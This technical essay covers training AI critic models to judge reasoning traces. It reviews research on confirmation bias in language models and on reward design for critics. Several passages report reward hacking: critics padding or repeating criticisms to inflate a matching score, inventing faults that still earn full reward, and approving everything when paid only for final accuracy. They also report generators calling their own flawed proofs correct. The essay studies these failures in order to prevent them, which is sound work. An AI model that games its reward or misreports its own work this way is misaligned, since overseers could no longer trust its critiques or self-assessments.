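To decide whether an objection bears on the conclusion, the critic has to work out what would follow if the objection were true. Injuries rose by 30%, so the risk per trip fell if trips rose by more than 30%, and went up if they rose by less. Either is plausible after a town paints new lanes, so an objection about the number of trips matters, while one about the cost of the lanes doesn't, however critical it sounds.

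Some models treat a negative-sounding fact as evidence against a claim even when it is irrelevant. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, showed models a claim that earlier evidence had defeated, then added a negative-sounding fact that changed nothing. Llama-3.1-70B labelled the new fact as weakening the claim in 83.9% of these cases. In a related test, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of irrelevant updates, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so after fewer than 1%.

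Whether a competent reader would readily raise the objection depends on the reader. A critic much stronger than the policy may spot a subtle statistical problem that few people would think of. Its objection could help correct the answer, but it would not show that the reasoning was careless. Access to the answer key can also bias this judgement, because the key reveals which consideration was decisive and may make that consideration seem obvious in hindsight. The critic should therefore make the judgement without the key.

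To judge whether a trace ignored a counter-argument, a critic has to read the whole trace for meaning. For example, a trace that says "exposure may have changed" has raised the objection that the number of cyclists may have changed, but a critic that looks for particular words, such as "cyclists", will miss it. A critic can also make the opposite mistake and accept a mention of the objection as an answer to it.

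If each of the four judgements were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right only 66% of the time. A critic should therefore record each judgement separately, so that developers can see which one failed.

### Making "obvious" measurable

Developers could measure how obvious an objection is by counting how many critics raise it independently. They could give 20 critics the question and the answer, ask each for its three strongest objections, and group the objections that make the same point. If 17 critics mention the number of cyclists and one mentions a change in how hospitals record injuries, the first objection scores 0.85 and the second 0.05. A trace would count as ignoring an obvious objection if it didn't answer one that scored above, say, 0.5. This procedure is a proposal that doesn't come from any source, and its numbers are invented.

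The critics should not see the trace at this stage, because it could prompt some objections and steer them away from others. The procedure resembles ScalePRM's vote on whether steps are correct, but here the count measures how readily the critics produce an objection, so a false objection could still score highly. The critic would have to judge each objection's truth and relevance separately.

With 20 critics, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.11. More samples would reduce that error but would not fix blind spots the critics share. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, warn that when models with similar designs or training data debate each other, they reinforce each other's errors, and the majority can win even when it is wrong. Sampling critics separately stops them from influencing each other, but 20 critics sampled from one model still share its training.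 Using several model families would help somewhat, but an objection that none of the models raises would still score zero, even if every traffic engineer would raise it.

Stock objections cause the opposite problem. "Correlation does not prove causation" applies to almost any causal claim, so most critics would raise it and it would score highly each time. Developers could subtract from its score the rate at which critics raise it against other causal answers, or accept only objections that name a specific missing fact. The wording of the request also matters. Kim and Torr found that models' factual accuracy changed depending on whether they were asked for evidence supporting a view or challenging it. A request for "the three strongest objections" similarly implies that three exist, so critics should be free to say they have none. Where human ratings exist, as they do for some philosophical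 objections, they would be a better standard.

### Three kinds of ignored objection

The same objection to the cycle-lane answer can go missing in different ways, and each gives the critic a different job.

| What happens to the objection | Invented example | What the critic has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model never raises it | The trace goes straight from the injury figure to "yes" | Think of the objection |
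| The model dismisses it without a reason | "More people may be cycling, but 30% is a large increase, so yes" | Judge whether the reply answers the objection |
| The model raises it in the reasoning but leaves it out of the answer | The reasoning notes that the risk per trip is unknown, and the answer says the lanes made cycling more dangerous | Compare the reasoning with the answer |

The reply in the second row fails because doubling the trips would more than account for a 30% increase. The third kind should be the easiest to detect, since the model has already written the objection. But the critic needs access to the reasoning, and some providers return only the answer.

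### Objections the model never looks for

A model that looks only for support for its answer is unlikely to find objections to it. Psychologists call this one-sided search confirmation bias, and Peter Wason studied it in 1960 with the 2-4-6 game. The player learns that the triple 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule and tests other triples to work out the rule.

Suppose the hidden rule is any three numbers in increasing order, and the player guesses "even numbers that go up by two". The player tries 8-10-12, 20-22-24 and 100-102-104, gets a "yes" each time, and grows more confident. Trying 1-5-20, which doesn't fit the guess, would also get a "yes" and prove the guess wrong.

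Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the game for language models in *Failing to Falsify*. They tested eight models, which they count as eleven because three Qwen3 models ran both with and without thinking mode (a long chain of thought before each reply). Each of the 80 test games started with a triple that fitted four different rules, one of which was the hidden rule. On each of 45 turns, the model stated its current guess, tested a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule.

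Another model translated each guess into a short program, which checked whether the tested triple fitted the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues then divided the number of tested triples that did not fit the guess by the number that did. In the example above, three triples fit the guess and one does not, so the ratio is 0.33. Wason's participants who got the rule right on their first announcement had an average ratio of 1.79, and the others averaged 0.24. With the standard prompt, the language models had ratios between 0.14 and 0.72, so in every setting they mostly tested triples that fitted their guess. The models tended to solve more games in settings with higher ratios.

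A low ratio does not always mean bias. As Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge, a test that fits the guess can still refute it if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. They consider their rules generally broad, but the test set includes some narrow ones, such as "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1".

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two prompts based on methods that help people. One told the model to pick a feature of the example triple and test a triple with the opposite feature. The other told it to look for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. They report that these prompts raised the share of rules discovered from 42% to 56% on average, but those figures match the average of only the six thinking-mode settings. In the five settings without thinking, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the first prompt and fell to 13% with the second.

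Thinking mode raised the models' success rates but did not make them try harder to disprove their guesses. With thinking turned on, Qwen3-32B solved 41% of games, up from 33%, but its ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. The fall in the ratio may overstate the real difference, because without thinking these models wrote only about eight tokens per turn and may have chosen disconfirming tests by accident.

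The experiment suggests that a critic could check a finished trace for any step that could have shown the answer to be wrong, and the cycle-lane trace has no such step.

Jhaveri and colleagues also trained the habit into Qwen3 models. They collected 72,000 test turns that a model had produced with the opposite-feature prompt, removed the prompt, and fine-tuned models to imitate the turns. The fine-tuned models did better on unseen rules. They also did better on the Blicket test, where the player puts objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on and by what rule. On that test, using the prompt directly worked better than fine-tuning.

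The last test used competition mathematics problems. When a model got a problem wrong, the researchers told it so and let it retry up to five times. Training on the number game raised the share of problems that Qwen3-8B eventually solved from 33% to 60% on AIME 2025 and from 30% to 40% on Beyond AIME, a harder set. The gains for Qwen3-32B were small and not statistically significant. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right, so a model that varied its answers more would also have scored higher. The model also did not have to find the objection itself, because the researchers told it that its answer was wrong.

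*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) found similar evidence in ordinary chains of thought. It tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and compared how strongly each model favoured an option before reasoning with the reasoning it then wrote. In the main analysis, which covers Mistral-7B on the common-sense benchmark CSQA, the model wrote shorter reasoning when it had a strong initial preference, gave fewer reasons for rejecting the other options and more often kept its first answer. Easy questions could produce the same pattern without bias, since a model that can already answer correctly has little need to discuss the alternatives.

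In another experiment, Wan and colleagues gave one model, the reader, another model's reasoning for an answer that wasn't the reader's first choice. They kept only cases where the reasoning contained enough information to answer the question. The reader adopted the answer the reasoning supported 38% to 51% of the time when its initial preference was strong, and 57% to 83% when it was weak. The reader's own reasoning can't explain the gap because it wrote none, though the two groups still contain different questions.

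### Objections that do not change the answer

A model can also identify an objection and still keep its answer. Sadhu and colleagues tested this with generated conversations about made-up things, so that models could not rely on remembered facts. In a conversation in this style, a model might be told that Kitylus normally glow and that Atool is a Kitylu, then asked whether Atool glows. The answer is yes, but it becomes no if the next message states that Atool is an exception. After each update, the model answered the question again and labelled the update as strengthening the claim, weakening it or having no effect.

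The measure of bias uses only turns where the model had just answered "yes":

$$\text{bias gap} = \text{accuracy after supporting evidence} - \text{accuracy after defeating evidence}$$

On these puzzles, GPT-5.1 had a gap of 0.94 and gave the right answer after only 3.5% of defeating updates. GPT-5-mini had a gap of 0.67. It correctly labeled the update as weakening the claim 95.4% of the time, but gave the right new answer only 20.3% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Recognizing that an update weakens a claim but failing to revise the answer correctly comes close to dismissing an objection without a reason. A critic could detect this by checking whether the answer follows from the model's own assessment of the evidence.

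The gap can overstate how often a model sticks to its initial answer. A model that moves from "yes" to "unknown" when the right answer is "no" is marked wrong, even though it changed its answer in response to the objection. GPT-5-mini kept its initial answer in only 2% of the cases where the right answer changed, against 43% for GPT-5.1. Question order also affects the results. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of the update first, Gemma-4-31B recognised a weakening update 26% of the time, down from 97%. A critic that makes four judgements may be just as sensitive to their order, so developers should test several orders.

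The findings on thinking mode seem to conflict with those from the number game, even for the same model:

| Qwen3-32B | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Number game: rules discovered | 33% | 41% |
| Number game: disconfirming tests per confirming test | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| DERELAB, puzzles about general rules and exceptions: bias gap | 0.67 | 0.01 |

The tasks differ in who supplies the evidence. DERELAB gives the model a contrary fact, and the model only has to work out what follows from it, which a long chain of thought can help with. In the number game, the model has to look for a contrary fact itself, and it can reason at length about its results without ever doing so. Jhaveri and colleagues distinguish between how a model selects evidence and how it interprets it. Wan and colleagues do not settle the question, because they did not test models that reconsider their answers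 during a long chain of thought.

If this explanation is right, a critic could be especially useful to a reasoning model, because it would supply the objection the model fails to look for. But DERELAB includes only two settings with reasoning enabled. In the other setting, which uses GPT-5-mini, the gap was 0.67 on these puzzles and zero on a second type, about properties that categories inherit. So reasoning does not reliably remove the bias, even when the model is given the evidence.

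### Objections missing from the answer

RPCBench shows how often an objection appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. Chen and colleagues had 31,172 responses from seven models with readable reasoning. In 6,625 of them (21%), the model noticed the faulty premise while reasoning but did not mention it in the answer. These were 27% of the responses in which the model noticed the fault. The rate ranged from 20% for GPT-5.5 to 31% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A critic that reads only answers would treat these cases as if the model had never noticed the problem.

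Longer reasoning did not close the gap between noticing the fault and mentioning it. Chen and colleagues sorted each model's responses into ten groups, from the shortest reasoning to the longest. In the seventh group, the models noticed the fault in 84% of responses and mentioned it in 63% of answers. In the tenth, they noticed it in 70% and mentioned it in 39%. Responses could not exceed 6,000 tokens, and the reasoning in the tenth group typically took up about 4,900, so some models may have run out of room for a full answer.

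Leaving an objection out of the answer is not always a fault. The rate was highest, at 73%, for requests that lacked some necessary detail. In one, a user asks which of two weight benches is better for heavy lifting and says that it must support their weight and their plates, but gives no number. The catalogue lists a 600-pound limit for one bench and no limit for the other. A model could notice the missing number, reason that only one bench has a documented limit, and recommend that one. This would handle the objection reasonably well, but Chen and colleagues would still count it as a failure, because they check only whether the objection appears in the reasoning and in the answer. A critic should also check whether the reasoning resolved it. Excluding this whole category of requests lowers the rate from 27% to about 19%, so such doubtful cases account for only part of the problem.

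## What a critic is rewarded for during its own training

A model with no special training makes the judgements described above unreliably, so developers often train a critic before they use it. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every critique, and critiques are harder to score than answers because no answer key lists everything wrong with a page of working. Developers therefore score something easier to check, such as whether the critic's verdict matches a human's or whether a revision that follows its advice is correct. A critic can find ways to earn any of these rewards without identifying the fault in the reasoning.

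### Agreement with human judgements

Many critics read a question and two responses, write a critique of both, and pick the response they judge better. The critic earns a reward of 1 if its choice matches a human's and 0 if not. The critique itself is not scored, and a critic that picks at random still earns half the maximum reward on average.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often a right choice comes with a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a data set in which people chose a response and wrote down their reasons, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each model's critique with the human one. A critique counted as flawed if it was unlike the human's, so one that found a real fault the annotator had missed would also count. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own right choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's,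 and 44% of those made by a small critic that other researchers had trained by rewarding its choices. In one example, the critic called two accounts of the French Revolution factually correct and preferred the first for its structure, while the human had preferred the first because the second contained errors.

Wang and colleagues then added a bonus for matching the human critique. A second model extracts the main points from both critiques and compares them. The match is scored by F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the critic's points that the human also made and recall is the share of the human's points that the critic also made. The critic gets a reward of 1 for a right choice, plus the bonus if F1 is above 0.5, and gets 0 for a wrong choice even if its critique matches the human's.

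Few data sets include human critiques, so they also trained a model to predict the bonus for data without them, and kept retraining it as the critic changed. The paper reports an average score of 0.648 on seven benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter version, against 0.616 without the bonus. But the seven scores it lists average 0.634, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. In a more practical test, they used each critic as a reward model to train a policy. Four language models judged the results, and on average they preferred the policy whose critic had learned with the bonus in 52% of comparisons and the other policy in 39%.

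The critic also learned to game an early version of this reward, in which Wang and colleagues used recall alone. It wrote far too many criticisms, and its training reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. If the annotator made two points and the critic makes twenty, including those two, recall is 1 but precision is 0.1. F1 is then 0.18, so switching to F1 removed the incentive to write extra criticisms.

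Longer training with F1 led the critic to a different trick, repeating the same criticism over and over. Its responses grew extremely long, and the bonus went up while its choices got worse. Wang and colleagues do not explain why repetition raised the score, but the comparing model may have counted every repeat as another match. Suppose the human made two points and the critic makes four, one of which matches, so F1 is 0.33. If the critic states the matching point ten times and each one counts, precision rises from 1/4 to 10/13 and F1 to 0.61, which is enough for the bonus. Wang and colleagues told the comparing model to check for repeated arguments first. That blocks this trick, but the bonus still depends on how another model reads the text.

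### Finding errors planted on purpose

Human raters can also miss faults, and many responses have no serious fault to find. OpenAI avoided both problems by planting faults when it trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that critiques code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and explained each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

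The same contractor then rated four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own explanations. A reward model learned to predict these overall ratings, and its predictions served as the critic's reward. The planted bug therefore affected the reward only indirectly, through the rater's knowledge of what a good critique should mention. When McAleese and colleagues used only ordinary answers, without the altered code, raters agreed less about which critique was better, and the critics were much worse in automated tests.

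By a rough extrapolation, an ordinary model would need about 30 times the trained critic's pretraining compute to match it on planted bugs. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with natural errors. Planted bugs are more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to spot, so success on one kind does not guarantee success on the other.

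A critic can improve its chance of naming the planted bug by making more claims, which also makes it more likely to invent a bug. The raters had instructions to prefer concise and accurate critiques, and reinforcement learning made CriticGPT more cautious. On natural errors, it could even be less thorough than ChatGPT without this training. McAleese and colleagues compensated with a search over 28 candidate critiques, which picked the one with the highest value of

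$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

A higher λ favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also raise more false alarms. The best setting for training a policy was unknown, because finding it would have required a separate training run for each setting.

### Whether the revision succeeds

When a program can check answers, developers can judge a critique by its effect instead of relying on raters. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called CTRL. The critic reads a programming problem and a draft solution, then writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. A separate, fixed model revises the draft. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares several critiques of the same draft,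 so a critique is reinforced only if it led to a better result than the alternatives.

Few critiques lead to a successful revision at first, so Xie and colleagues began by training the critic to imitate example critiques. To produce the examples, they ran the drafts, gave a model hints based on the results, and had it write critiques. Then they removed the hints and fine-tuned the critic on these critiques.

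The table shows the results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, as percentages of all drafts.

| Source of the critique | Correct after revision | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | | |
| Same model, no critic training | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| After imitation | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

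Only 7.88% of the first drafts were correct, and the imitation-trained critic led to revisions that made 38% of those correct drafts wrong. Reinforcement learning cut that share to 11%. With the critic trained this way, three rounds of critique and revision raised the success rate to 15.15%. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one it had trained with.

Reinforcement learning hardly improved the critic's verdicts, however. Their F1 score, averaged over passing and failing programs, was 61.2 before training, 68.6 after imitation and 69.1 after reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on the revised program, so a critic could still earn it after describing the bug wrongly or writing out a working solution. Xie and colleagues found that programs revised with CTRL were less similar to their drafts than programs revised with self-critique (average similarity 0.31 against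 0.48), and took this to mean that the critic readily recommended major changes. The lower similarity could also arise if the critic often told the other model to start again, which was one of the hints used in the imitation stage.

### Why a critic objects too little or too much

A critic has to tell right drafts from wrong ones and give advice that helps repair the wrong ones. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that rewarding a critic only for the revisions can improve its advice while making its verdicts worse. In this setup, a fixed model, the actor, writes a draft *y*. The critic judges each step and the final answer and suggests changes, and the actor then writes a revision *y′*. During training only, an answer key gives *o* = 1 for a correct answer and *o* = 0 for a wrong one.

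They first tried three rewards on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems:

$$r_{\text{refine}} = o(y'), \qquad r_{\Delta} = o(y') - o(y)$$

$$r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{wrong draft, right revision} \\ 0.2 & \text{right draft, right revision} \\ 0 & \text{wrong revision} \end{cases}$$

With either of the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative. The actor made fewer correct drafts wrong but got little better at fixing wrong ones. With the third reward, the critic became too aggressive, and the actor fixed more wrong drafts but kept making correct ones wrong. In all three cases, the critic got better at judging either correct drafts or wrong drafts and worse at judging the other group.

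The first two rewards produce similar critics because they are almost the same reward. The draft exists before the critic writes anything, so subtracting *o*(*y*) changes the reward for every critique of that draft by the same amount.

An invented example shows why the first reward discourages objections. The actor writes 100 drafts, and 90 are right. One critic approves them all. A second critic objects to 8 of the 10 wrong drafts and, by mistake, to 10 of the 90 right ones. The actor fixes 4 of the 8 wrong drafts but introduces errors into 6 of the 10 right ones. That leaves 88 right drafts with the second critic, compared with 90 with the first.

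| | Right after revision | Total under *r*<sub>refine</sub> | Total under *r*<sub>correction</sub> | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 | 90 | 18.0 | 90 |
| Objects to 18 drafts | 88 | 88 | 20.8 | 88 |

A critic paid only for final accuracy does better here by approving everything, even though the other critic catches most of the mistakes. The correction reward reverses the ranking, and final accuracy falls. In general, if a draft is wrong with probability *p*, and an objection repairs a wrong draft with probability *f* and spoils a right one with probability *s*, objecting raises the expected accuracy only when

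$$p f > (1-p)\, s$$

In the example, *f* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.6, so the critic should object only if the draft is more than 55% likely to be wrong. The correction reward lowers this threshold to 19%, because keeping a right answer earns only 0.2, which multiplies the right-hand side by 0.2. Of the 18 drafts that drew an objection, 44% were wrong, which is between the two thresholds. Under either reward, a critic that could pick out the drafts most likely to be wrong would earn more than one that approved every draft, but neither reward directly trains that skill. Xi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that rewards based on the actor's answers don't take the critic's verdict into account.

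### Training the verdict first

Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for its verdict on the draft:

$$r_{\text{dis}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{the verdict matches the answer key} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second stage adds the reward for a successful revision and keeps part of the reward for the verdict. In the 2026 conference version, Xi and colleagues give the quantity to maximise as the average of

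$$r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1 r_{\text{dis}} - \beta_2\, \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{I}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{II}})$$

The KL term measures how far the critic's outputs have drifted from those of the first-stage critic, and β₁ is 0.2. So the critic can learn to give better advice, but its reward falls if its verdicts get worse.

Rewarding correct verdicts does not by itself stop a critic from approving everything. In the example above, approving everything also gave more correct verdicts, 90 against 88. If right drafts and wrong drafts each counted for half the score, the critic that objects would score 84% and the one that approves everything would score 50%. Developers whose actor is mostly right would need this kind of balancing. The actor was right less often in Xi and colleagues' experiments. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths (MATH), GSM8K and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice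 algebra questions.

| | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no critic | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
| Accuracy with a CTRL critic | 53.9 | 81.4 | 65.0 |
| Accuracy with Critique-RL | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 |
| Correct verdicts, CTRL critic | 71.4 | 83.4 | 71.7 |
| Correct verdicts, Critique-RL | 85.2 | 90.4 | 78.1 |

The average gain over no critic is 9.0 points. Nearly all of it comes from the first two test sets, since the gain on AQuA is only six of 254 questions. On two test sets that the critic had not trained on, the average gain was 5.7 points. The baseline for the verdict figures is a critic that approves every draft, which would be correct 75.7% of the time on GSM8K because that is how often the drafts are correct. Retroformer, an older method that also uses only the results of revisions, reached 77.1% there, only slightly better than this baseline.

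A critic uses extra computation, because every final answer takes a draft, a critique and a revision. To account for this, Xi and colleagues compared the most common answer from a number of complete rounds with the most common answer from three times as many plain drafts. The rounds with a critic made better use of the computation.

The evidence that the order of the two stages matters is weaker. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, skipping the first stage lowered accuracy from 48.6% to 47.6% on MATH and from 56.7% to 53.9% on AQuA. Replacing *r*<sub>refine</sub> with *r*<sub>Δ</sub> in the second stage produced the same drop on AQuA, although the two rewards should train the critic in the same direction on average, so differences of that size on AQuA may be noise. Removing the verdict reward and the KL term from the second stage had a larger effect. Correct verdicts fell from 82.8% to 77.7% on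 MATH and from 69.9% to 61.6% on AQuA.

Even the full method never scores the critic's explanation. A critic could solve the problem itself, compare its answer with the draft's and tell the actor which answer to give. It would get every available reward without checking the draft's reasoning.

### Whether an outside check confirms the fault

A critic can be rewarded for the objection itself if the objection can be checked independently. In *RLAC* (2025), a generator writes a response and the critic names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false date in a biography or an input that would break a program. An outside validator checks the claim. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the fault is real and 0 if it isn't, and the generator gets the reverse. Both models train on the results, so the critic has to keep finding new weaknesses as the generator improves.

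A response meets every requirement only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so if the critic finds that requirement, the method doesn't have to check the rest. After training, 88.9% of the facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies were correct, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every fact. The critic's method used about 77,000 checks, while the other used 439,000. On programming, the critic's method had a smaller advantage, with an average score of 56.6 against 55.9 for a method that ran far more tests.

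Two further experiments with the smaller Qwen3-4B show which parts of the method matter. When random labels replaced the validator's findings, accuracy fell to 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. When the critic stayed frozen, accuracy was 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% reached with a critic that kept learning. But the generator achieved this partly by stating less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared to 21.6 with the learning critic and 19.6 before training.

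This reward gives the critic nothing for an invented fault, which is an advantage over the other rewards. But it gives as much for a trivial fault as for a serious one, and the critic never learns to approve a response because it always has to name a fault. The validator also limits what the critic can usefully say. Checking against Wikipedia can expose a wrong date, but it could not settle whether the cycle-lane answer should have considered the number of cyclists.

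### Training a critic for premature commitment

Rewarding a critic based on the answer key would discourage valid objections when a model commits early to a correct answer. Mang and colleagues found "miracle steps", where a model gives the right answer without deriving it. A critic trained with Critique-RL gets the most reward by approving such a step, because an objection would count as a wrong verdict and a revision could only leave the answer correct or make it wrong.

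A critic for this fault would need labels that show whether the model settled early, when it settled, and whether the question needed reasoning at all. Truncation probing can supply the first label without human annotators, which is why Gai and colleagues call their measure annotation-free. For the second, Pan and colleagues define the settling point on multiple-choice questions as the first checkpoint from which the final option stays in the lead. They apply this definition to wrong answers, but it works equally well for right ones. The third label is needed because settling early on an easy question is no fault, and it would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from an audit of the reasoning.

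Probing can also produce bad labels. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a first run with a limit of 1,024 tokens, in which reasoning seemed to make models commit to a wrong answer less often. But 31 of the 35 reasoning traces with no recorded commitment had run out of tokens before giving an answer, and the apparent benefit disappeared with a limit of 4,096. Forced answers also vary, so Zhou and colleagues also use a stricter label for early correct answers, which requires the same answer at two checkpoints in a row.

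The labels would often be unbalanced. On CSQA, at most 17% of traces counted as prematurely confident, so a critic that never reported the fault would be right at least 83% of the time. The rate also depends on which model wrote the trace. The detector that Li and colleagues used flagged 44% of traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and none from Gemma 3 27B. A critic trained on both could get much of its reward by recognising the model.

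Developers could get more certain labels by planting the fault themselves. To plant premature commitment, they could tell a model the answer, ask for working that leads to it, and then delete the hint. To plant an ignored counter-argument, they could take a sound trace, cut the sentences that deal with an objection, and reward the critic for naming what is missing. Neither procedure comes from a published source. A critic might also learn to spot the editing instead of the fault, so developers would need to test it on faults that arose naturally. *Committed Before Reasoning* describes an example in which a model recommends walking to a car wash and never works out how the car will get there.

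RLAC's reward could be used here too. The critic would name the sentence by which the answer was already fixed. To test the claim, developers would cut the trace there and make the model answer ten times without further reasoning. This takes far less compute than probing the full trace. Because the critic could always be right by naming the last sentence, only claims about an early part of the trace should count.

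Nobody appears to have published a critic trained to report premature commitment. Zhou and colleagues test a critic meant to flag a different fault, in which a model has the right answer early and loses it later. In one test, with the threshold for flagging fixed in advance, it flagged none of the traces with that fault. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses early commitment to detect shortcut reasoning, but its prompts for judging a partial trace are about whether the trace will lead to a correct answer. Gai and colleagues penalise premature confidence without a critic.

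## Checking whether the critic's objections are real

A critic rewarded only for correct verdicts can give any reason for them. DeepSeek faced this problem when training a model, released in November 2025, to write mathematical proofs with a critic as the main source of reward. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes how the company trained another critic to check the first one's objections.

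### Scoring a proof

An answer key is little use for proof problems, because the question often states the conclusion already. The critic, which the paper calls the verifier, therefore has to judge the argument itself, without a reference solution. It lists the faults it finds, then gives the proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or a severe gap. Under these criteria, a proof should fail if it jumps to a true conclusion through the "miracle steps" that checking against an answer key would miss.

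For training data, DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from a competition mathematics website, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s′*, the verifier earns

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

as long as its response has the required format. This reward has a loophole, which an invented proof can illustrate. The task is to show that *p*² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime *p* greater than 3:

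> Since *p* is odd, *p* − 1 and *p* + 1 are consecutive even numbers. Their product *p*² − 1 is therefore divisible by 8, and hence by 24.

Suppose the expert gives the proof 0 because it never shows that *p*² − 1 is divisible by 3. One critique points out that gap. Another claims that the product of two consecutive even numbers need not be divisible by 8, which is false, because one of the two is always a multiple of 4. Both critiques give a score of 0 and earn the full reward. If the proof were correct, an invented fault would lower the score and so reduce the verifier's reward, but there is no such penalty when the proof is flawed.

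### Meta-verification

DeepSeek's remedy was meta-verification, which judges whether the faults a critic reports exist and justify its score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it reports are baseless and 0.5 if only some are. If none are baseless, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its score doesn't match the faults it found. DeepSeek trained a meta-verifier to predict these ratings and multiplied its rating into the verifier's reward:

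$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score can't make up for a baseless analysis. For the proof above, the rewards would be:

| What the critique reports | Score given | *R*<sub>score</sub> | *R*<sub>meta</sub> | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missing factor of 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the false claim about 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
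| Both | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No faults | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As the last row shows, the meta-verifier is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof has obvious errors. Meta-verification therefore catches invented faults but not missed ones, and only the score reward discourages the verifier from missing them. In the prompt for checking their own verifier, Rahman and colleagues also ask whether the verifier overlooked an error in any step it had approved.

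After DeepSeek added meta-verification, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before, so nobody could have found the invented faults from the scores alone. The rise in quality is weaker evidence, because the meta-verifier produced both quality figures and had also supplied the reward. Some of the gain could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

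Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) rely more on people to check critiques in *AdvancedMathBench*. Experts recorded the faults in 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems, and a model then compared each critique with the experts' notes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 70.6% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.8% for reasons that matched the notes. Across all the models tested, the average drop was 12.3 percentage points.

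Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier with each kind of reward. The one rewarded only for its verdict rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs, and the one rewarded for agreeing with the expert notes rejected 72.1%. Both accepted about 66% of valid proofs. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the difference in rejections amounts to fewer than five proofs. If the difference is real, the expert notes may explain why the second verifier got better at judging proofs when DeepSeek's did not. The notes list the faults the critic should have found, so the reward can penalise it for missing one.

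Both projects depended on experts who could say what a proof must contain, and Olympiad marking has agreed standards for that. On the cycle-lane question, informed readers might disagree about whether an objection matters, and neither result shows that experts could label those objections as consistently.

### What the proof writer earns

The policy, which the paper calls the generator, writes a proof and then assesses it in the verifier's format. DeepSeek asked for the assessment because generators tended to call their own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults. With *s* now standing for the verifier's score and *s′* for the generator's score of its own proof, the reward for a correctly formatted response is

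$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 (right) | 0.5 | 0.88 at most |
| 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 (wrong) | 1 | 0 |

The third row assumes that the generator names real faults. The reward of 0.88 in the second row requires the meta-check to rate the assessment as sound. This should be rare, because the generator would normally have to report a fault to mark down a correct proof. If the meta-check finds that fault baseless, the reward falls to 0.76. If the assessment gives 0.5 without naming a fault, the score doesn't match the analysis, and the reward is 0.82.

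An honest report of failure gets far less reward than a correct proof, so the generator does best by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes. But honesty counts for more on hard problems than 0.24 suggests, because DeepSeek trained with GRPO. Suppose all 16 proofs of a problem are wrong, and eight of the responses report the failure. Under the original GRPO formula, those eight get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, the same as if half the proofs had been correct.

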